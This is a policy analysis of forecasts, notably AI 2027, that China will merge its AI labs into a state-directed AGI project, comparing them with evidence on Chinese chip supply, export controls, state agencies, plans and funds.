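# Forecasts of a centralized, state-directed Chinese AGI effort

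## What would a centralized Chinese AGI effort be?

A centralized Chinese AGI effort is a hypothetical national programme in which Beijing would put the country's AI chips and best researchers to work on a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Several forecasts for the late 2020s assume such a programme will exist. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), has it begin in mid-2026. How plausible such a programme is depends partly on what "centralized" means, since the word covers arrangements that differ greatly in what they would require of Chinese companies.

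AGI means AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all mental work, though definitions vary. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* defines it as human-level performance or better on most cognitive tasks. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* defines it more strictly, as an autonomous system that outperforms experts in virtually every domain. The companies closest to meeting either definition are the frontier firms, which train general-purpose models at or near the best level available. In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. These firms use accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Huawei's Ascend line. Compute is the processing power these chips supply.

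### How a model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts to improve the model's outputs. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across something like the whole internet. Engineers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the standard accelerator of that period, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, and a large run gets perhaps 40% of that. Repeating GPT-4's pretraining would therefore take 10,000 H100s about two months. In *AI 2027*, the fictional American company that leads the race builds data centres for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, 500 times as much as GPT-4.

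The number of chips is only part of the difficulty. During pretraining, the chips must exchange results every few seconds, so one slow group can hold up the rest. Pretraining therefore works best on thousands of fast, similar chips with quick links between them.

Reinforcement learning comes after a shorter stage that teaches the model to follow instructions. The model attempts tasks such as coding problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Much of the computing in this stage goes into producing the attempts, which many machines can do in parallel without waiting for one another. Harder tasks need longer attempts and more of them, so the supply of chips limits this stage too.

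Experiments also use chips, though outsiders see little of this use. Before a firm commits months of computing time to a large training run, its researchers test new designs and data mixtures in many small ones. A firm with few chips tests fewer ideas, or tests them at a scale too small to predict how the full model will behave. Scarcity has also shaped what Chinese researchers work on. Brookings points to their work on designs that activate only part of a model at a time and on less precise number formats, both of which get more out of the same hardware. It adds that some of the Chinese models' performance may come from training on the outputs of American models, though probably not most of it.

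Answering users' queries also uses computation, so a popular chatbot competes with research for the same machines. Serving users needs a different kind of chip from pretraining, because how fast a chip can fetch data from memory often matters more than how fast it can do arithmetic. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* judges it arguably better than an H100 for serving users.

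A firm with one stock of chips has to divide it among all of these uses. Several firms acting together could give each use its own data centre, which is a large part of the appeal of a national project.

### Export controls and the mixture of chips

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022 to limit the compute that Chinese companies can devote to frontier models, military or civilian. The first rules covered Nvidia's A100 because it combined high arithmetic speed with fast links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links, and Washington restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia then sold the H20 until April 2025. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls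 and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Few chips arrived at first, partly because Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. A US commerce official said in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. When deliveries started in August, Chinese authorities licensed them case by case, and most of each company's allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

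Chinese firms therefore use whatever chips they can get. In early 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tried to count them all. It measured each chip in H100-equivalents, meaning the chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision divided by that of an H100.

| How Chinese firms got the compute | H100-equivalents (median) | Range | Main chips or places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchase from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia H20, H800, A100, A800 |
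| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 |
| Chinese manufacture | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C |
| Rental from data centres overseas | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Mostly Southeast Asia |

The total is about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, and the wide ranges are justified. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 for smuggled chips alone, almost 50% more than the smuggling figure in this total. The conversion to H100 equivalents also overstates the performance of some chips. ChinaTalk counts each Ascend 910C as about 0.77 of an H100, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs only 60% as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*.

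Beijing could not move the rented chips in the table's last row to a site of its choosing for a national project, because they are in other countries and often belong to other people. Excluding them leaves roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. The US has since restricted the rentals too. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold in the regulators' own unit. This threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, a tiny number by the standards of frontier training. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

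Domestic chips are filling more of the gap each year. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China, 34% of the market, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon had between 3% and 7% each. Domestic chips have gained ground more slowly in training than in sales. Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models in July, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026). However, Shen's *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (2026) found that a growing number of Chinese laboratories were trying local chips for the earlier phases of training.

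American rules also limit China's own chip supply, because they bar Chinese designers of advanced chips from using factories abroad. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator's processor, is another bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output of compute could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

### The parts of the Chinese state

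The Communist Party has authority over the government. Its central leadership consists of General Secretary Xi Jinping, the Politburo and commissions that set priorities across ministries. One of these, the Central Science and Technology Commission, was created in 2023. IGCC, a University of California research institute, sees it as a return to the party-led science system of the Cold War (IGCC 2025).

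The State Council, China's cabinet, and its ministries rank below the Party centre. The National Development and Reform Commission handles planning and large infrastructure, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees industry, and the Cyberspace Administration regulates online content and algorithms. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes fierce competition between agencies, in which the Cyberspace Administration overtook the science ministry as the main force in technology regulation after 2020.

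Provinces and cities carry out much of what the central government announces, using their own budgets and investment funds. Their officials earn promotion by producing visible results in favoured sectors, so each has a reason to want a local AI industry. The central government also owns the three big telephone companies and the main grid operator. Together, these state-owned enterprises control the cables and most of the power lines that any large computing project would need.

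Private firms train most of China's leading models. They answer to owners and customers, but the state can do them serious harm. Singer and Sheehan recall that during the crackdown on technology companies after 2020, the authorities halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and in some cases took board seats. Companies also influence the state. When regulators drafted very strict rules for generative AI in 2023, Baidu and other companies lobbied against them alongside Chinese scholars, and the final rules were less strict.

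### Steering, pooling and merger

The mildest degree of centralization is steering, in which the state sets goals and rules and provides money, while firms stay separate. China does a lot of this. For example, the city of Beijing reimburses firms for 40% of what they spend renting Chinese-made compute and 30% of what they spend on foreign compute, according to American Affairs. The higher rate encourages firms to use Chinese chips, but they still decide what to train and keep the result.

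Pooling goes further, because separate owners share chips, data or research results that they would rather keep from their rivals. A 2025 Chinese plan for intellectual property is a step in this direction, at least on paper. It requires firms that take part in major state projects to contribute proprietary work to national pools, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s New National System*. If companies pooled compute, one company's data centre might pretrain a model while a competitor's ran the experiments for it, as Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine for late 2026.

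In a merger, the laboratories come under one management with one research programme. Researchers change employers, or at least bosses, and someone has to decide which laboratory's model to keep. *AI 2027* describes a Chinese example, in which a collective under the fictional company DeepCent absorbs the country's best researchers. The closest real case is American and much smaller in scope: Google's 2023 merger of Google Brain and DeepMind, both of which it already owned.

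A centralized project doesn't have to be in one place. Kokotajlo and colleagues put their merged project on a single guarded site, the Centralized Development Zone, with a giant data centre and housing for researchers beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. But a merged laboratory could also be spread over several sites, like the leading American company in the same scenario, which has campuses across the country linked by fibre cable. Rival companies can also work at the same site without sharing resources. China's planners have designated eight national computing hubs, but a company that rents machines in one of them gains no access to the machines in the next hall. The main advantages of a single site are protection against spies and sabotage and fast connections between chips, but it needs an enormous amount of electricity in one place.

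The forecasts concern pooling, merger and the secured site, but much commentary on Chinese policy offers evidence of steering and treats it as evidence of all the others. The vocabulary makes this mistake easy. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project within an "increasingly centralized" planning apparatus, and RAND (2026) finds that industrial policy under Xi has become more centralized and more closely tied to security. Both may well be right about planning. But a government can centralize its plans and still leave a dozen companies racing one another to fulfil them, and American Affairs describes the same system as one in which the central government has not yet decided on a single approach to AI. Evidence of pooling would have to come from inside the firms, such as one company training a model on a competitor's chips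 or the two sharing unpublished weights.

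## What do the AGI forecasts say China will do?

*AI 2027* describes what would happen inside Chinese firms in enough detail that its claims can be checked. Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025 as a story running to the end of 2027, with predictive accuracy as their stated goal. They worked forward one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added in November 2025. They also warn that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. The Chinese programme in the story starts shortly before that point and takes its full form after it.

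### From shared information to a merged laboratory

The scenario's leading American and Chinese AI companies, OpenBrain and DeepCent, are fictional. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented DeepCent because they thought DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others all had strong AGI projects, and they didn't want to single one out. By mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. That gap is larger than release dates alone would suggest, because Kokotajlo and colleagues reasoned that OpenAI had probably had a model of similar ability to o1 in-house some months before it released o1 in December 2024. DeepSeek released the comparable R1 a month after o1.

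At this point in the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. The General Secretary has long preferred manufacturing to software and distrusts software companies, and until now he has avoided a big push into AI. He changes his mind when hawks in the Party warn that China can no longer ignore the race to AGI. AI 2027 calls his response the nationalization of Chinese AI research, but his first step is only to set up a mechanism through which AI companies share information.

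The companies begin pooling their work in mid-2026. At first they share only ideas, because their data centres are busy finishing earlier work. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide tasks among their data centres. The merger is complete around mid-2027, with the best researchers in a collective under DeepCent that shares algorithms, datasets and chips. Meanwhile the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) goes up beside the Tianwan nuclear plant. It already has enough power for the largest single cluster in the world, but it is at least a year away from having the chips to use it.

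AI 2027 forecasts that from mid-2026, almost 50% of China's AI compute will be working for the collective and over 80% of new chips will go to the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ). At that stage the companies are still running their old workloads on the chips they have supposedly contributed, so the first figure overstates how much compute the collective is really using.

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why the CDZ has only 50% of the compute and 80% of new chips. The other half of the compute runs services across the economy, especially the recommendation algorithms of websites and social networks, and much of it sits in small clusters scattered around the country. Companies had also already secured large orders of new chips for other purposes, and they don't want to give the national effort everything. Chinese companies have interests of their own almost nowhere else in the story. Their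 resistance doesn't last, and by the end of 2026 the CDZ's share of new chips passes 90%.

The merger alone doesn't let China catch up. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest model, and DeepCent uses it to speed up its own research. Washington retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do no serious immediate damage because the CDZ's operators have cut it off from outside networks and divided it internally. In August DeepCent is still two months behind OpenBrain and progressing at half its pace, mainly because it lacks compute. China then has 10% of the world's compute, against 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies combined. AI 2027 describes centralization as China's only advantage.

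AI 2027 also concedes that a pooled stock of Chinese chips would be less useful than its total processing power suggests. China needs more chips for the same processing power, which strains the connections between them, and the chips come in different makes that are hard to link. Some can't run CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programs rely on. These problems make training code slower, more complicated and more prone to failure. In the scenario, DeepCent largely solves them within about a month and reaches nearly American levels of efficiency, but only with the help of Agent-2, a stolen American model.

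AI 2027 forecasts that the United States might centralize too. In February 2027 the American president considers nationalizing OpenBrain but decides against it on the advice of technology executives. By August the White House has a contingency plan to seize rival companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. In one of the scenario's two endings, Washington combines the leading American projects, according to a summary by the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. The forecast about China therefore partly reflects a general view of how governments behave when they believe they are in a race. The difference is that Beijing acts more than a year earlier than Washington.

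### The numbers behind the zone

Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, worked out its chip figures in a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Each year, chips become about 1.35 times as efficient and factories make about 1.65 times as many, so newly built compute grows roughly 2.25-fold. Dean expects China to keep a roughly constant share of the world total, because poorly enforced export controls let smuggling continue while domestic production grows.

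In the scenario, China's own stock doubles from 1.5 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025 to 3 million a year later. Of the increase, 450,000 comes from smuggled Nvidia chips, 800,000 from two million Huawei Ascend 910Cs, and 250,000 from about a million legally imported chips. The table shows the stock from then on. Entries marked "implied" aren't stated in the scenario but follow from its numbers or from Dean's.

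| Date in the scenario | China's compute (H100-equivalents) | Share working for DeepCent | At the CDZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 3 million | Almost 50% | Over 80% of new chips start to arrive |
| February 2027 | 5 million (implied) | About 70% (implied) | 2 million, or 40%; 2 GW of power |
| August 2027 | 8.3 million (implied) | 75% | 5 million, or 60%; 4 GW of power |

The figures for February 2027 are not quite consistent. Kokotajlo and colleagues put two million chips in the CDZ, 40% of China's five million. They get two million by taking 80% of the 2.5 million chips China has added since early 2026. But China only starts sending 80% of its new chips to the CDZ in mid-2026, when it already has three million. It adds two million more by February, and 80% of that is 1.6 million, or 32% of the total.

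To reach 40%, China would have to send every chip it acquired after mid-2026 to the CDZ, or move about 400,000 H100-equivalents there from other sites. The AI Futures Project's summary has "all" new chips going to the CDZ, which contradicts the scenario's text. The summary also gives the CDZ 10% of the world's AI compute, but two million H100-equivalents would be about 5% of the 40 million that Dean projects worldwide for the end of 2026.

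The later numbers are more consistent. Between February and August 2027, China adds about 3.3 million H100-equivalents and the CDZ adds three million, or roughly 90% of them, which matches the stated rise in that share from 80% to nearly 100%. According to the main text, almost all of China's compute now works for DeepCent, but a footnote lists 60% at the CDZ and another 15% elsewhere. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about how many chips China has, but each makes the concentration look faster or more complete than the scenario's own inputs support.

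DeepCent's compute also extends beyond the Tianwan site. In February 2027 OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute, and Dean puts the leading American company's average for that quarter at seven million H100-equivalents. DeepCent would then have about 3.5 million, including 1.5 million outside Tianwan. So even this scenario, the most centralized of the published forecasts, has the merged laboratory working across several sites in early 2027.

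Estimates of China's actual chip supply allow a partial check of the scenario, which implies that China had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. ChinaTalk's total is close, at 2.8 million, and a second, independent team reached nearly the same number, although ChinaTalk is confident of its total only to within an order of magnitude. But the scenario wrongly places all of its chips in China. Without overseas rentals, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million. Epoch AI's work implies a similar number, about two million at the end of 2025, since its median estimate for smuggled chips would be roughly a third of China's total.

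This makes the scenario's "almost 50%" a bigger demand than it seems, because half of three million is 1.5 million, more than 80% of the compute that ChinaTalk places inside China. To gather that much compute in mid-2026, the government would have had to either take chips from the recommendation algorithms and small clusters that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected it to leave alone, or persuade the foreign owners of rented compute to cooperate.

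China's share of world compute has been closer to the forecast. Another *Compute Forecast*, written for a later scenario about Europe, puts the share at 11% in 2026 and cites an Epoch AI estimate of 11.5%. But that estimate measures electrical power, and Chinese chips tend to do less computation per watt, so China's share of actual computation is probably somewhat lower.

### Where the merger comes from

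Dean bases projections of chip production on factory capacity, packaging, memory and announced spending, but the forecast that China's many projects will become a "single national AI effort" has no comparable basis. Dean also projects that China will devote 90% of its AI compute to AGI development by the end of 2027. One passage puts that share at 20% in late 2024, and another puts it at 40%. Only the lower figure fits Dean's estimate that Chinese AGI projects were then using 2% or 3% of the world's compute.

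Chinese companies could raise the share of their chips used for AGI development to 90% without merging. Dean expects Google to raise its share from about 30% to 90%, and Meta from about 30% to 80%, with no order from Washington. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could do the same out of fear of one another. Using most of their chips for AGI would show how much they wanted it, but they might still be rivals.

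*AI 2027* bases its forecast of how China will organise its AGI effort on a judgement about what a worried General Secretary would do. Wargames and expert comments give that judgement some support, but the precision of the chip numbers doesn't make it more reliable. A reader could accept every figure in the table's second column and still think that Beijing would subsidise the firms and otherwise leave them alone.

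### An earlier forecast with no blueprint

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted AGI by 2027 and a race for it between the United States and China. In its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he tells readers to plan for a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He expects the Chinese Communist Party to react, as Washington would, when AI starts to automate software engineering and AI companies' revenues soar. He compares China to Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was competing seriously a year and a half later.

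China would compete by building more than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. Aschenbrenner argues that Chinese factories can already make good enough chips, even if they cost two to three times as much for the same performance. The largest training clusters would eventually need 100 GW, and he thinks electricity would limit them more than chips would. In a decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the entire United States had. Stolen algorithms could be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger.

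None of this depends on how the Chinese effort is organised. A dozen rival companies could build the power stations and data centres, and the security services could pass stolen algorithms to all of them. Aschenbrenner also allows that the Chinese government may be incompetent, or may see AI as a threat to the Party and stifle it with regulation. The essay is often cited alongside *AI 2027*, but it supports only the claim that Beijing will try very hard, not that it will do so through one laboratory.

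### Five futures, one Chinese consortium

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios, and China behaves differently in each. The scenarios vary by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced AI. The centre chose them partly to provoke thought and assigns them no probabilities.

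| Scenario | What the Chinese state does |
|---|---|
| Plateau | Treats AI as one priority among many once progress stalls |
| Big AI | Invests heavily in chips and AI, but stops short of an all-out race |
| Diplomacy | Fails to set up a streamlined military programme, then limits the release of models by agreement with Washington |
| Arms race | Forms its AI companies into one consortium and pools their compute |
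| Take-off | Backs a leading private company and finds it a partner with more chips |

"Arms race" closely resembles *AI 2027*. In mid-2026 the Chinese president orders the country's AI companies into a consortium with the government. They stop publishing model weights, pool their computing resources and plan to move researchers to a new AI zone near the Three Gorges Dam. The state also tells SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to prioritize AI chips over mobile phone chips. Early in 2027 Chinese agents steal an American company's models. China catches up by June, but falls somewhat behind again later in the year because it has weaker infrastructure and lacks the practical know-how that stolen files don't contain.

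The resemblance between *AI 2027* and "Arms race" shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because the Centre for Future Generations sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, while developing its scenarios. Even the number of people who know the American secrets is similar in the two stories. In *AI 2027*, 250 people know what Agent-2 can do, and in "Arms race", 200 know about the secret programme.

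The forecasts differ on what triggers the Chinese merger. In *AI 2027*, China centralizes because its leaders see that it is falling behind. In "Arms race", China centralizes after discovering that the American president has started a secret project with the three leading American companies. If "Arms race" is right about the trigger, the likelihood of a Chinese merger depends largely on what Washington does first.

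The forecasts also differ on how safe the central site would be. American cyberattacks fail against the CDZ, but in "Arms race" one disables much of the Three Gorges site's power supply in February 2028 and sets China back a month. Concentrating the work also makes it easy to notice. The press learns of the project within months because satellite images show vast construction in Hubei province and well-known Chinese researchers stop posting on social media.

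AI advances even faster in "Take-off", but Beijing still doesn't merge any companies. The Centre for Future Generations assumes that both governments will avoid "cumbersome state-run projects" and give their strongest companies money, data and chips. China's champion is UnboundAI, a fictional private firm that continues to publish its models while its chief executive advises the country's leaders. The president arranges an alliance between UnboundAI and a technology giant with plenty of chips, which multiplies UnboundAI's compute by five. The two companies pool resources, but their researchers stay where they are. The alliance would give one laboratory much of what *AI 2027* expects from a merger and leave most of the industry untouched.

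### How the forecasts have aged

AI Futures Project has graded part of its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares measurable progress during 2025 with the scenario and finds that it moved at about 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, depending on how one combines the categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, but nearly half of them concern compute, which was mostly on schedule, and AI Futures Project thinks this method gives compute too much weight. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. One exception was OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals, which the scenario put at three to nine months, whereas the top American companies were actually within about two months of one another.

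The grading stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't cover the Chinese merger, but it suggests how to adjust the merger's date. The AI Futures Project calculates that at 65% of the original pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It thinks somewhat later dates are more likely. The same adjustment moves the General Secretary's order from mid-2026 to about March 2027, and the completed merger from mid-2027 to the autumn of 2028.

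This adjustment makes sense only if the order is a reaction to what AI can do. If Chinese leaders respond to something else, such as American policy or the state of their own chip industry, there is no reason to expect political decisions to move at 65% speed. The 65% figure also covers only 2025. Still, the lack of a CDZ by mid-2026 is not alone a strong reason for someone who found the original forecast convincing to abandon it.

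*How did Leo do?* (2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March, checked the main claims of Aschenbrenner's essay against the evidence, with Anthropic's Claude doing most of the analysis. One reader replied that the predictions had held up well except perhaps for the race with China, which was central to the essay's thesis. This is only one comment, but it concerns the part of the essay that a centralized Chinese effort would depend on.

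In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. They make AI research public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030, as Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explained when they announced the scenario. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction, and Kokotajlo repeated this in a July interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The scenario's many companies therefore reflect what the project would like to happen and do not amount to a retraction of the Chinese merger in *AI 2027*.

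*Introducing Plan A*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, assumes that the Chinese state can track the country's chips. Under the plan, the US and Chinese governments would tell their chip companies to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records from Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would help to trace the rest. The team estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. This may be hardest in China, where many chips are smuggled and the recorded buyer of a smuggled chip is rarely its real user. A national AGI project would need the same inventory before it could pool chips. It would also have to decide what each chip worked on, which would require far more control over the companies than inspecting them does.

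## How does Beijing steer AI development?

Several agencies share responsibility for AI in China, which has no AI ministry. According to Sheehan in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, China's top leaders chose the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), to coordinate the others after ChatGPT showed them how far they were behind the United States. They did not announce the decision publicly. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a working group across ministries but could not confirm it. It is unclear how well the coordination works, and a national AGI project would need someone with much clearer authority.

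### Who does what

The NDRC has considerable power over funding and leads AI Plus, the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy. It also oversees the National Data Administration, which the government created in 2023 to make more economic use of data. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is responsible for AI in industry and for many technical standards. SASAC, which supervises the central government's companies, runs an AI campaign for them, as the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reports. In October 2025, SASAC launched a 51-billion-yuan ($7.2 billion) fund for their investments in emerging industries, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Oct. 31)* (2025).

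If any existing body could run a national AGI project, it would probably be the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. Many earlier Party groups of this kind could only try to coordinate agencies of roughly equal rank. The commission can allocate research money, according to MacroPolo's *The Technocracy*, and the whole Ministry of Science and Technology serves as its executive office. The commission soon made the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other bodies accept its oversight of the major research projects they manage with central funding.

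Ding Xuexiang heads the commission, as Zheng reported in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body*. Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making group, and his government portfolio includes the NDRC and the finance ministry. He therefore oversees research grants, economic planning and the budget, which is good evidence that Xi has centralized science policy.

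But the commission's influence comes mainly from public research money, which the frontier firms don't depend on. A university laboratory that loses its grants has to change its plans, whereas DeepSeek relied on the profits of its founder's hedge fund and took no outside investment until 2026. Even among the institutions that do need grants, MacroPolo expects the commission to have trouble getting everyone to follow its direction.

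### From a Politburo meeting to a call for bids

AI in manufacturing shows how a priority moves through this system. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that AI development should make full use of the "new whole-of-nation system", the Party's term for concentrating state, company and university resources on chosen technologies. Leaders of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) met on 3 June to turn this into a work programme, according to the Jamestown Foundation. In August, the State Council published the AI Plus policy.

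In January 2026, MIIT, SASAC, the National Data Administration and other agencies published a detailed plan for factories. By 2027 they want manufacturers to use three to five general-purpose industrial models and 1,000 industrial AI agents, according to American Affairs. They also hope to produce two or three companies with enough global influence to dominate their ecosystems, according to CSET's translation, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. In July, MIIT and six other departments invited bids for 24 technical tasks across six areas, including AI, according to Ma (2026), *China launches innovation task program targeting AI, robotics and key tech*.

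Beijing also steers AI development through research grants from a national programme for "next-generation AI". When the programme's office opened its first round of projects for 2026, NYU Shanghai, a joint Chinese-American university, advertised the call to its researchers. A call circulated this openly is very different from the forecast of a guarded site beside a nuclear plant.

The tools of the whole-of-nation system mostly keep teams separate and make them compete for work. The 15th Five-Year Plan, in EUCLERA's English translation, lists open competitions for key projects, "race-track" selection (in which several teams work on the same problem), and subsidies that the state pays only after a project succeeds. It also lists a special mechanism for deploying talent to major tasks, which a planner might use as a first step toward merging laboratories.

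### Adoption has targets and frontier models don't

The two main documents are AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026 and which runs to 2030. The table shows what each requires. It uses EUCLERA's text for the Five-Year Plan and CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) for AI Plus.

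| | AI Plus | 15th Five-Year Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Over 70% penetration of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and over 90% by 2030 | Full implementation of AI Plus across the economy, public services and government |
| Frontier models | New architectures, more efficient training and "multi-path technology exploration" | Better architectures and algorithms, and "exploring pathways towards general AI" |
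| Compute | Faster progress on the technology of very large clusters | Feasibility studies for building very large clusters |
| Openness | Support for open-source models, tools and datasets | A stronger open-source ecosystem |

The State Council's adoption targets are less demanding than they look. The percentages apply to smart devices and agents, and the devices include AI-powered phones, cars, computers and wearables. American Affairs instead describes the targets as measures of how deeply AI has penetrated six fields, including science, industry and government. The State Council doesn't say what the 70% is a share of. China could probably reach 90% by replacing old phones, even if the AI models it used were well behind the frontier.

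The Five-Year Plan sets no numerical target for frontier models. Of its 20 headline indicators, the closest to AI is the share of GDP from the digital economy's core industries, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5%. This target is "anticipatory", meaning that planners expect the economy to reach it largely by itself. They reserve "binding" targets for things like grain capacity and carbon emissions.

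In EUCLERA's translation, the plan calls for "unconventional measures" in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The list is open-ended, so the measures could extend to AI models, but the listed items closest to AI are chips and basic software. AI comes in the next section, under milder language about strategic deployment. Press coverage gave a different impression, with MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reporting the pledge as one of "extraordinary measures" to become a leader in AI and quantum technology.

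This makes sense if chips are what hold Chinese AI back. It also makes the phrase weaker evidence of a step towards a merger, because better chips would help a dozen rival firms as much as one national laboratory. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China doubts that the state can do much more to speed up advanced chipmaking, which she considers an engineering problem. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert responses to the plan, she argues that Beijing can achieve more by making better use of the chips China already has. The need to use them better could eventually become an argument for pooling them.

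The emphasis had not shifted by November 2026. NDRC officials said at a news conference that they would deepen AI Plus through 2030 to create new sources of economic growth, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

### The national AI fund

The state invests directly in AI companies mainly through the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. The fund was set up by January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), according to *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (Global Times, 2025). That was before the plans it supports, three months ahead of Xi's instructions to the Politburo and seven months ahead of AI Plus.

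According to American Affairs, the AI fund has provincial matching requirements, so provinces that want national money usually have to commit their own. But according to zhangxinyue (2025), the AI fund's full 60 billion yuan came from its sole limited partner, the third phase of the national chip fund, which drew its own 344 billion yuan from 19 state investors, including the finance ministry and six large banks. Any provincial matching must therefore happen later, when the AI fund invests alongside local governments. Such a rule would tend to spread the money among provinces that can afford to take part, whereas a national project would concentrate it in one place.

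The size of the funds also shows that Beijing prioritizes chips. The chip fund's three phases total 687 billion yuan, based on figures in ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. That is more than ten times the AI fund's capital, even after subtracting the 60 billion yuan that went from the chip fund to the AI fund.

In June 2026 the AI fund bought into DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan, nearly as much as the fund's entire capital. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied 20 billion, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the AI fund 1 billion, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). TechCentral.ie reports that the fund had intended to lead the round.

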